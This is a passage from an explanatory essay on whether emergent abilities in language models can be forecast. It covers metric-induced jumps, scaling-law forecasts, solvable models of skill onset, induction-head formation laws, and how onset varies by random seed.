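Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks on which others had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92 per cent of the reported jumps occurred under two scores, exact match and multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other. The 92 per cent figure depends partly on how often people use these two scores, since a widely used score will appear in many reported jumps even if it causes none. A comparison within Google's LaMDA models avoids this problem. On tasks where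 LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the same models with the Brier score instead.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one set of small networks trained to compress and reconstruct pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This proves that a scoring method can create a jump, but not that scoring methods created all the jumps in language models.

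Schaeffer went further than the paper when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some reported abilities appear to be mirages and that nothing in it rules out real ones.

### Jumps that matter and jumps that remain

Jason Wei, who led the paper that defined emergent abilities, replied in a Quanta Magazine article (reprinted by Nautilus) that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. For most purposes he is right. If the correct sum is 378, an answer of 978 has two of three digits correct but is wrong by 600. A computer program with one wrong token may not run. For users, therefore, the ability appears suddenly, even if the model improved gradually.

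The ability is still predictable despite this objection. Someone who cares only about perfect answers can still forecast them by measuring the chance of getting each token right, which changes smoothly, and calculating the share of perfect answers from it.

A more serious objection is that some jumps remain even with smoother measures. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic made it in the same article, and *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge). Even when the researchers measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct choices, the results on both tests stayed flat up to a certain point and then began to rise.

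MMLU was also one of the original examples of a jump. Ganguli and colleagues report that models from DeepMind's Gopher family with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, where guessing gives 25, and the version with 280 billion scored 60. The answer to an MMLU question is one of four options, so multiplying many small probabilities cannot explain the rise. A cutoff in the grading could. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the grade from 0 to 1, while the Brier score only improves from 0.605 to 0.405. But a cutoff cannot explain a bend in the probability itself. Berti and colleagues find in their survey that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others.

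Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, also pointed out in the Quanta article that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly, or when. They chose a smoother measure after they had the large models' results. To show that an ability was predictable, someone has to publish or record a forecast before the large model exists, or at least make one without using its results.

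### A forecast made before training ended

OpenAI did this for GPT-4's score on the HumanEval programming exercises. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It fitted the curve

−average of log(pass rate) = *α*·*C*^(−*k*)

where *C* is computing power, and *α* and *k* are positive constants.

Taking the logarithm of accuracy reverses the effect that makes exact-match scores jump. If an answer has *L* tokens and all must be right, then −log(accuracy) is *L* times the loss per token. So if the loss follows a power law, −log(accuracy) does too. This reasoning is only approximate for programs, because many programs can solve the same exercise, but it suggests why OpenAI's curve worked.

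Suppose *k* is 0.25 and a small model solves an exercise once in a thousand attempts, so −log(pass rate) is 6.9. With a thousand times the computing power, −log(pass rate) falls to about 1.2, a pass rate of 29 per cent. On an ordinary graph, a rise from 0.1 to 29 per cent would look as if the ability had appeared suddenly.

OpenAI included only exercises that every model used in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It also noted that performance on a single exercise sometimes gets worse with scale. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or computing power, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Still, this is much better evidence of predictability than a curve smoothed afterwards, and it covers a thousandfold increase in computing power.

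### Fine-tuning small models to find an onset

OpenAI's method fails when no existing model ever succeeds, because there is no pass rate to extrapolate. For such cases, Snell and colleagues tried to predict the onset, the model size or moment in training at which an ability first appears. They used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task.

A model that does no better than chance when it sees a few examples in its instructions may do better after fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves the onset to weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They describe the score by a flat line that bends upwards:

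score = *A*·max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

Here *B* is the score of a model that lacks the ability, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, and *A* is how fast the score then rises. Loss means the model's average loss on ordinary text before fine-tuning. A second formula describes how the onset depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k*·(log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants to fit. The researchers fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples, fit both formulas together, and then extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which a model will have the ability without fine-tuning.

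They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models. They fitted the formulas using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which had trivial ability at most on the tasks, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The four tasks were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). Every forecast of the loss at which ability appears was within 0.1 of the true value. They also left out later checkpoints to measure how early a forecast could succeed.

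| Task | Computing power at onset, as a multiple of the most used for a successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

An error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16 per cent. They predicted that the ability would begin to emerge at a loss about 0.15 below that model's. According to the Llama 2 scaling law, reaching that loss would require roughly 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because Llama 2 has no model of that size.

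The four successful forecasts were also easier than real ones. The larger OpenLLaMA models already existed, and Snell and colleagues chose tasks on which they knew the ability appeared. The tests therefore don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never arrives. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning shifts the onset. It may speed up a change that further training would have caused anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. Still, the study shows that two models that both score at chance can respond differently to fine-tuning, and forecasters can measure this difference even when scores are flat.

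### Why forecasts of test scores often fail

Multiple-choice scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one, so they may not be easier to forecast than programming scores, even though they look simpler. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how these scores are calculated, step by step, for five model families and twelve tests.

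The calculation starts with the probability a model gives to the correct answer among all possible continuations of the text, then divides it by the total probability of the listed options. The model gets the point if the correct option has the largest share. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong options 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The correct answer's share is 50 per cent, so the model gets the point. A larger model might double the correct answer's probability to 0.04 but raise the first wrong option's to 0.05. The correct answer's share would then fall to 40 per cent, and the larger model would lose the point.

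The researchers measured how closely the result for each question correlated with computing power. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Dividing that probability by the total for the listed options reduced the share to 40 per cent. Scoring only whether the correct option had the highest probability weakened the correlation further.

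The Brier score did not make results on single questions predictable, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. In the earlier LaMDA result, the Brier score made the jumps disappear, but a smooth average over a whole test does not guarantee that single questions follow a predictable trend. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters should also model how probability moves among the wrong options, which might make these tests predictable.

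Factors other than multiple-choice scoring can also make test scores hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related test scores to loss. Only 18 (39 per cent) followed a smooth and predictable curve. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

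The share of predictable tasks depends on how people run the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of another project that had used ten of the same tasks. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first project but not in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal it. So 39 per cent is not a fixed limit on what can be forecast, but forecasters still can't assume that a new task will follow a simple curve.

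The choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one set of training data looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A loss curve helps forecast an ability only if the text is closely enough related to the task.

### How accurate forecasts are in 2026

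*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted curve with a neural network trained to forecast using public checkpoints of other models. The network receives a model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens, so it can use details that averaging the losses would remove. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked for model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

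A low average error doesn't guarantee that a method can predict sudden rises. A forecaster who was wrong by one point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on one other would have an average error of about two points. The large error would hardly matter for most tests, but it would matter a great deal if that task measured a dangerous ability.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace part of the irregularity to poor choices of hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate. Small models are very sensitive to them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of the combinations they tried came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations per model size, they could not fit a reliable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was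 accurate. Some forecasts may therefore have failed because researchers extrapolated from badly trained small models.

To infer abilities from loss, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their size or design differs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites contrary evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently. Even if the finding holds, it can't show what a model with a lower loss than any before it will be able to do, because the abilities at a given loss are known only once some model has reached it.

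The results on tuning also come from very small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted their laws to models with up to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million, about 1/650 the size of GPT-3. They warn that extrapolation magnifies small errors, and that better scoring makes test results less irregular but doesn't remove the irregularity.

Forecasting the most advanced models is difficult for two more reasons. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that nobody had tested earlier methods of this kind on hard reasoning tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Developers also now train models extensively after the main run, which is called post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this often brings out hidden abilities, so models trained with similar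 computing power can differ widely. A forecast based only on the computing power of the main run cannot account for these differences.

### What has to be measured beforehand

A jump caused by the scoring method is not evidence that an ability is weakly emergent or that training is computationally irreducible. The score is a known function of other quantities, and if those change regularly, forecasters can calculate when it will rise. But that regularity is an empirical macro law, so they must choose the task in advance, work out what a correct answer depends on, and measure that quantity in smaller models while scores are still close to zero.

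For three-digit addition, all of this was possible in 2020. The small GPT-3 models already gave some probability to each correct answer, and averaging over a few thousand sums could have shown progress well before exact match did. It is less certain that this average would have led to a forecast of 80 per cent, because the loss on sums fell so steeply between 13 and 175 billion parameters that a small error in the slope would have changed the forecast considerably.

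## Abilities whose onset can be calculated from the parts

Measuring the loss of small GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems could not have shown why it fell so steeply or whether it would keep falling. Answering those questions would require deriving the loss from the model's parts, without training the model first. Researchers have found ways to do this for some much simpler networks and tasks.

### Learning many parities at once

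The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. The string 1101 has three ones, so its parity is odd. In the sparse parity problem, the answer depends on only a few of the bits. For example, a network might receive 32 bits and have to give the parity of three of them, without any indication of which three. The three bits can be chosen in 4,960 ways, and knowing two of them doesn't help predict the answer, because the third reverses it half the time.

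*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) introduced multitask sparse parity, a version with many such tasks. Extra control bits indicate which task the network faces, and each task has its own relevant bits. Some tasks are much more common than others. The *k*th most common appears with frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*α*), where the researchers choose *α*. The popular explanation of scaling laws assumes the same pattern for the skills that language requires.

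Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, treat each task as a separate skill and describe how well a model has learned it by a strength between 0 and 1. In their simplified model, the strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, much as a signal in a real network passes through one layer of weights and then another. Each training step changes *a* in proportion to *b*, and *b* in proportion to *a*. While both are tiny, almost nothing happens. As they grow, each speeds up the other, until the skill is nearly perfect and little error remains to correct. The exact solution is an S-shaped curve:

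strength of skill *k* = 1 / (1 + (1/*r* − 1)·e^(−2*η*·*p*ₖ·*T*))

Here *r* is the initial strength, *η* is the learning rate, *p*ₖ is the share of examples that need skill *k*, and *T* is the training time. If *r* is one in a million, the strength stays below 10 per cent for nearly three quarters of the time it takes to reach 90 per cent.

*T* appears in the formula only in the product *p*ₖ·*T*, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. The timetable below applies this to five skills with *α* = 0.6, a case Nam and colleagues studied. The first onset, at step 1,000, is arbitrary, and the others are calculated from it.

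| Skill | Share of examples | Onset | Share of the loss left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | step 1,000 | 41% |
| 2 | 20% | step 3,000 | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | step 5,800 | 11% |
| 4 | 6% | step 9,200 | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | step 13,100 | 0% |

With only five skills, the total loss falls in visible steps. With thousands, each step is small and overlaps with its neighbours. By time *T* the model has learned roughly the *K* most common skills, where *K* is proportional to *T*^(1/(*α*+1)), and the skills it still lacks account for a share of the examples proportional to *K*^(−*α*). Combining the two gives

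loss ∝ *T*^(−*α*/(*α*+1))

which is a smooth power law. For *α* = 0.6, training ten times as long removes about 58 per cent of the loss.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found the same contrast between single skills and the total in a real network trained on 64 parity tasks of different frequencies, each with two relevant bits. The loss on each task dropped sharply, but at different times, and the drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for a typical task. The network generally learned more common tasks earlier, though not always, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and onset.

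### From the formula to a real network

Nam and colleagues built the correct parity functions into the simplified model, so it only has to learn how strongly to use each one. A real network also has to discover which bits matter. To account for this difference, they added one constant that slows learning. They trained a small two-layer network on a single skill, and it learned about 22 times as slowly as the simplified model. With the constant fixed at that value, the formula gave roughly the right onsets for a network learning five skills at once.

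They made similar forecasts for the amount of data and the size of the network. A network needed about 800 examples of a skill to learn it. At the frequencies in the table, it should therefore learn the most common skill when the training set reaches about 1,350 examples, and the rarest at about 17,700. Each skill also took about four neurons, and the network tended to use its neurons for the most common skills first. The forecast for network size was the least reliable, because some networks used neurons for a rare skill while a more common one had none.

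The formula is a shortcut derivation for the simplified model, but a forecast for the real network also needs a measurement. The derivation gives the shape of the curve and the ratios between onsets, and a training run that uses little compute gives the scale.

Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on the same problem with *α* = 0.9. Its onsets followed the predicted pattern, in which the *k*th skill takes *k*^1.9 times as long as the first, so the fifth should take about 21 times as long. Even on this task, however, real networks take longer than the formula implies to perfect a skill, because several neurons contribute to it and some of them learn slowly. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the exponents of the power laws depend to some extent on the settings of Adam, a widely used training method. With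 the settings that worked best, the exponents tended to lie between *α*/(*α*+1) and *α*, the value that a rival theory predicts. For *α* = 0.6, training ten times as long could therefore remove anything from 58 to 75 per cent of the loss.

### Skills that build on other skills

Parity tasks are independent of one another, which makes the mathematics easy. Many real abilities are not. A model that can already square a number, for instance, has a much easier way to compute *x*⁸ than one that can't. Minniti and colleagues therefore propose that

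time to learn a skill ∝ difficulty / frequency

where the difficulty depends on which skills the network already has. Learning one skill can then bring forward the onset of another.

They tested this with tasks that combine two parities using the logical operation NAND, whose result is 0 if both inputs are 1 and is 1 otherwise. Suppose a network has learned only one of the parities. When that parity is 0, the answer must be 1. When it is 1, the answer depends on the other parity, and the network can only guess. On average, half a bit of uncertainty remains. In the experiment, the loss on one such task fell to almost exactly this level, stayed there for a while, and dropped again when the network learned the second parity.

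The order of learning also depended on how common each task was in the data. When a composed task and the simpler task it built on were almost equally common, the network learned the simpler one first. When the composed task was five times as common, the network usually learned it first, without using the simpler one as a step. A forecaster who knew only which skills a task logically contains would therefore sometimes get the order wrong.

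In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) calculated how the onset of a composed ability depends on the data. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Its sentences could describe a man as tall, for example, but could not describe a telephone that way. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps and learned which verbs could connect which nouns after about 1,000. Learning which descriptions suited which nouns took much longer, because the training text contained only some of the valid pairs.

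The model has to infer the other pairs. If the text describes a man as tall, a lawyer as tall and a man as stoic, the model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic too. If each noun and property is drawn as a point, and each pair in the text as a link between two points, this inference follows a path from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "stoic". Percolation theory describes when scattered links join into one large cluster. With *E* nouns and *K* properties linked at random, this begins at about √(*EK*) links. A class of 90 nouns and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, but a large cluster starts to form once about 400 of them are linked.

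Since the model sees new pairs at a steady rate, the theory implies that the onset should be proportional to √*K*, so with four times as many properties it should come twice as late. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this relationship. The model also appeared to infer pairs it had not seen. At the point where its improvement sped up, remembering the pairs it had seen could have given a score of at most about 20 per cent, but it went on to reach 30 to 35 per cent.

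The theory failed to predict the onset of a closely related ability. The model also had to put scrambled sentences in order. For sentences that describe a noun, this ability appeared at a time proportional to *K*^1.5, so four times as many properties delayed it eightfold instead of twofold. When the researchers doubled the number of nouns, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They can't explain either exponent, but suspect that the ability depends on other mechanisms that the model learns at the same time.

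Zhao discusses the parity and percolation models together with a third, in which a simplified transformer learns to fit straight-line relationships to the examples in its prompt. The model memorises the relationships used in training if there are too few different ones, but with enough variety it learns a method that also works for new ones. In the limit of very large inputs and data sets, researchers can calculate where this change occurs. Zhao says all such models should predict a curve, not just offer an analogy, and the parity and percolation models do this at least in part.

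### How an induction head works

Parity has little to do with language, but researchers have also studied the onset of a mechanism that forms in real language models. Suppose a text mentions Zelda Quorn and, some pages later, "Zelda" appears again. A good guess for the next word is "Quorn", even if the model never saw this name in training. The mechanism lets the model predict B after the sequence A, B … A.

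A transformer does this with attention heads, components that let each position in the text collect information from earlier positions. It takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Quorn" carries the information "preceded by Zelda". When "Zelda" comes up again, the head in the later layer searches for a position with that record, finds "Quorn", and raises the probability that "Quorn" comes next. The later head, or the pair together, is called an induction head.

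Induction heads appear abruptly during training, at about the same time as a sharp fall in the loss. Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2022 that these heads account for most in-context learning. Others have since attributed learning tasks from examples to a different set of heads, so predicting when induction heads will appear does not necessarily predict when in-context learning as a whole will.

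### Deriving the onset of an induction head

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem to a form they could solve. Their model reads *N* item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must return that item's label. Each item and each label is a list of *D* random numbers, and the model has 28*D*² weights, or 280,000 if *D* is 100.

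They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, however large *D* and *N* are. The proof uses a symmetry in the data. Rotating all the items together produces equally likely data, so the average training step must be the same for both. Only very regular arrangements of weights stay the same under every such rotation, and 19 numbers can describe any of them. Weights that are all zero fit this pattern, and each step preserves it. The 19 numbers are therefore enough to work out all 280,000 weights and calculate the next step.

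This result depends on four assumptions that do not hold in ordinary training.

| Assumption in the proof | Ordinary training |
|---|---|
| All weights start at zero | Weights start at random values |
| Each step uses the average over all possible data | Each step uses one batch of text |
| Items, labels and position markers have no preferred direction | Words have related meanings and very unequal frequencies |
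| The model has two layers with one attention head each, and stores their results separately | Models have many layers and heads, and add the results together |

Muşat and colleagues checked the result by training the model on random batches instead of the average over all data. The final weights had the structure they had predicted.

In these experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it. Another makes the final item attend to the label whose record matches it. The third copies that label to the output. When the researchers held the other 16 numbers at zero, the induction head still appeared, slightly earlier than before. The experiments showed that three numbers are enough, while the limit of 19 is a theorem.

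The derivation of the onset time assumes that only these three numbers can change, that training proceeds continuously instead of in steps, that all inputs are at right angles to one another and have the same length, and that the question always concerns the last pair. The head counts as present once all three numbers exceed one half.

The number that controls copying grows first. Even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the correct label. That label makes up only about one part in *N* of the average, so the signal is weak and the number takes a time proportional to *N* to grow. The number that controls matching depends on the faint trace of each item that the untrained first layer passes to its label. This trace is also proportional to 1/*N*, so the signal for matching is proportional to 1/*N*² and its number takes a time proportional to *N*²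 to grow. Once copying and matching work, the remaining number receives a strong signal and grows quickly. The total time is proportional to *N*² when *N* is large, so doubling the context length makes the onset about four times as late.

This is a shortcut derivation of how the onset depends on *N*. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so it isn't enough on its own to predict the training step at which the head will appear. But finding that step takes little compute, because it requires simulating only three numbers instead of 280,000.

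### A fitted law for real text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the onset of induction heads in models trained on ordinary English web pages. To detect these heads, they gave a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one the first time. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters and also studied six public Pythia models with up to 7 billion.

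From 35 models in all, they fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads appear:

*N* = *T*·*B*^0.63·*C*^0.38, with *T* = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

In this formula, *N* is a number of tokens, not of pairs, and *T* is a constant. *B* is the batch size (the number of stretches of text in each training step), and *C* is the context size (the number of tokens in each stretch). The formula leaves out the number of parameters because it made no significant difference.

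With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the two powers are 5.74 and 13.9. Multiplying them by *T* gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 training steps of 16,384 tokens each. In models that Aoyama and colleagues trained with these settings, induction heads appeared after about 53 million tokens on average, so the formula's estimate was about 13 per cent too low.

Across the 35 models, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the observed onsets was 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the researchers had fitted it to the same models, and because a token count includes batch size and context size by definition and would correlate with them to some extent anyway. In a stricter test, they fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and used it to predict the number of training steps for the rest. It explained between 77 and 93 per cent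 of the variation, which is still good for a formula with three constants.

Aoyama and colleagues also tested whether induction heads would form at all. They generated text while controlling how often a token repeated an earlier one, and how often the repeated token had the same successor as before. They trained 60 models on such texts and fitted a boundary between the conditions in which induction heads formed and those in which they didn't. If 10 per cent of tokens were repeats, the same successor had to follow about 37 per cent of the time. If half were repeats, about 20 per cent was enough. The boundary is another fitted curve, but it predicts whether induction heads form, which the formula for *N* does not. With ordinary text and contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, for example, none formed.

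The formula for *N* is an empirical macro law, since nothing about attention heads implies exponents of 0.63 and 0.38. Muşat and colleagues' *N*² result, by contrast, follows from the learning rule and the model's structure.

### Opposite answers about context length

Muşat and colleagues' derivation predicts that doubling the context length quadruples the number of training steps before an induction head appears, whereas the fitted law predicts that it reduces the number by about 35 per cent. Under the fitted law, the number of training tokens still rises by 30 per cent, because each step contains twice as many.

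Both can be right, because the tasks differ. In the simplified task, the model answers one question per sequence, whatever the length, so more pairs only make the right label harder to find. In ordinary text, the model predicts every token, so a longer context gives it more to learn from in each step, including more repeated pairs of words. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits outweigh the added difficulty at first but level off as contexts grow. They saw some signs of a later onset at the longest contexts they tried, but can't say whether the pattern is general. If it is, the fitted law will fail for long contexts, and the derivation indicates why.

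The fitted law is the better guide to when induction heads will appear in a developer's next model, as long as the settings are similar to those already tested. The derivation is exact, but applying it to ordinary text would get even the direction of the effect wrong. It is useful because it identifies one cause of delay, which a curve fitted to the total effect cannot separate from the others.

### The mechanism came first

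In all these cases, researchers knew the mechanism before they calculated its onset. Nam and colleagues wrote the parity functions into their formula. Lubana and colleagues designed the language whose structure the model had to learn, and they state that a predictive theory requires describing that structure first. Other researchers had described induction heads several years before Muşat and colleagues derived when one would form. Aoyama and colleagues needed a test that detects induction heads to fit their law.

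Predicting an ability that nobody has seen is harder. Astronomers made a comparable prediction in physics when they used Newton's theory to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and an observer then found Neptune near that position. None of the theories of onset described here has led to a comparable discovery. They predict when a known ability will appear, and sometimes the order in which several will appear, but someone must first list the abilities.

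The proof about 19 dimensions comes closest to removing this requirement, because it doesn't mention induction heads. It starts from the task, the model and the learning rule, and derives every way the weights can change. Someone who had never heard of an induction head could in principle have discovered one by studying the equations for the 19 numbers. In practice, Muşat and colleagues chose the task and the simplified model after examining an induction head in a trained transformer, and they identified the three important numbers by running the training. Ordinary language also lacks the symmetry that reduced 280,000 weights to 19 numbers.

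Another approach is to extract the list of skills from a trained network. Minniti and colleagues used saved checkpoints of a transformer that learned to write numbers as English words to identify separate units of skill and when each appeared. Lubana and colleagues suggest finding groups of tasks that improve at the same moment, working out what structure they share, and designing a test for that structure. Such methods can supply the variables for forecasting a later training run, but they require observing an earlier one first. Zhao lists as an open question whether anyone can forecast a threshold from small-scale results and variables inside the model.

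This is less of a problem for mechanisms that also form in small models. Induction heads appear in a two-layer network with 50 million parameters, which takes little compute to train and study, and Aoyama and colleagues found no sign that the onset changes in larger models. Researchers can discover such a mechanism in a small model and forecast it in a large one. If a mechanism forms only in the largest models, researchers cannot discover it in a smaller one first, so these methods cannot predict its first appearance.

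## Onset that differs by chance between training runs

The fitted law for induction heads gives the same onset for every run with the same batch size and context size. But if a developer repeats a training run with another seed, some abilities may appear much earlier, much later or not at all. Although the seed is one of the micro facts that help determine the onset, nobody knows how to calculate the onset from it without training the model, so forecasters have to treat the outcome as random before the run begins.

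### Models that succeed and models that fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured these differences by training small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed. They trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. They also trained models to count in sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds for each size.

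At many sizes, some models did well on the longer problems, others failed at almost all of them, and few fell in between. As the researchers added layers or widened them, a larger share of the addition models succeeded, and the successful ones scored higher. Both changes were gradual over most of the range. But the most common score jumped abruptly, because at some size successful models began to outnumber failing ones.

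Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't see the two groups or the share of runs in each. Suppose the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes, and a model that fails scores zero.

| Model size | Chance of success | Score if the model succeeds | Average score over many seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 60 | 18 |
| 3 | 50% | 70 | 35 |
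| 4 | 70% | 80 | 56 |
| 5 | 90% | 90 | 81 |

A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a clean jump, in which every model up to some size scores zero and every larger one succeeds. The jump may come between any two neighbouring sizes. In 41 per cent of cases, at least one model fails although a smaller one succeeded, so the curve goes up and down. All five models succeed only about 1 per cent of the time, and the scores then rise smoothly from 50 to 90. If the researcher trains only the three largest sizes, the chance of a smooth curve is 32 per cent.

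Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve on the counting task, using the same data and settings. The series of models with seed 93 had the sharpest jump, and the series with seed 205 came closest to a straight line. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so the models in each series are in effect independent draws even though they share a seed.

The chance of success sometimes rose abruptly from zero. On the addition task, highly successful models appeared once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. On the counting task, one-layer models failed on the longer sequences however wide they were, though they were nearly perfect at the lengths used in training. Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for learning the skill. Most models succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone who trained one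 model per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

### Whether the scoring creates the two groups

Exact match can exaggerate such a split, so Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer. This measure changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but the addition models still fell into two groups.

The researchers looked for the same split in larger language models. Training these from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they took two public Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news and questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero while another scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing.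 Above 20 per cent, all 80 versions scored around that level or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level when exam questions made up only 10 per cent of the mixture.

A model can score near zero on a four-option exam if it doesn't answer in the required format. The experiment therefore shows mainly that learning the format depends on the seed, and is weaker evidence about knowledge of the subjects. It also doesn't show how much complete training runs would differ, because all versions shared most of their initial weights. Still, the split also appeared in the loss on exam questions, whereas the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 versions had a single smooth peak, so a forecaster who knew only the training loss would have had little basis for telling the groups apart.

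Chance can also determine which of two behaviours a model acquires. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both of two possible rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, which is correct in English, moves the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on such cases, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule. The larger models were more consistent, but the behaviour of any one of them was harder to predict.

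Changes in the chance that a training run succeeds can make an ability seem to get worse with scale. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider, because the share of models that succeeded temporarily fell. Among the successful models, average accuracy rose throughout. Something similar might explain reversals such as GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, but checking this would require many training runs at each size.

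### Attention patterns and the moment of onset

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the moment within each run when an ability appears. They used checkpoints from Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Most of these runs come from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, who trained 45 models to add to the existing five.

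In one test, a model reads a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and has to predict the missing token. Baherwani and colleagues counted the ability as present once the model gave the correct token a higher probability than any other. Some of the smaller models never gained the ability, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models gained it earlier on average, although the onset varied widely among models of the same size.

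The probability of the correct token stayed very small for a long time and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump did not come only from the scoring rule. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of each 143,000-step run, so the rise may have been gradual within that interval.

The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention patterns, meaning how strongly each head draws on each earlier token. In one model, two attention heads spread their attention almost evenly before the onset. Afterwards, one concentrated on the preceding token and the other on the token to be copied, which is essentially the two-step mechanism of an induction head.

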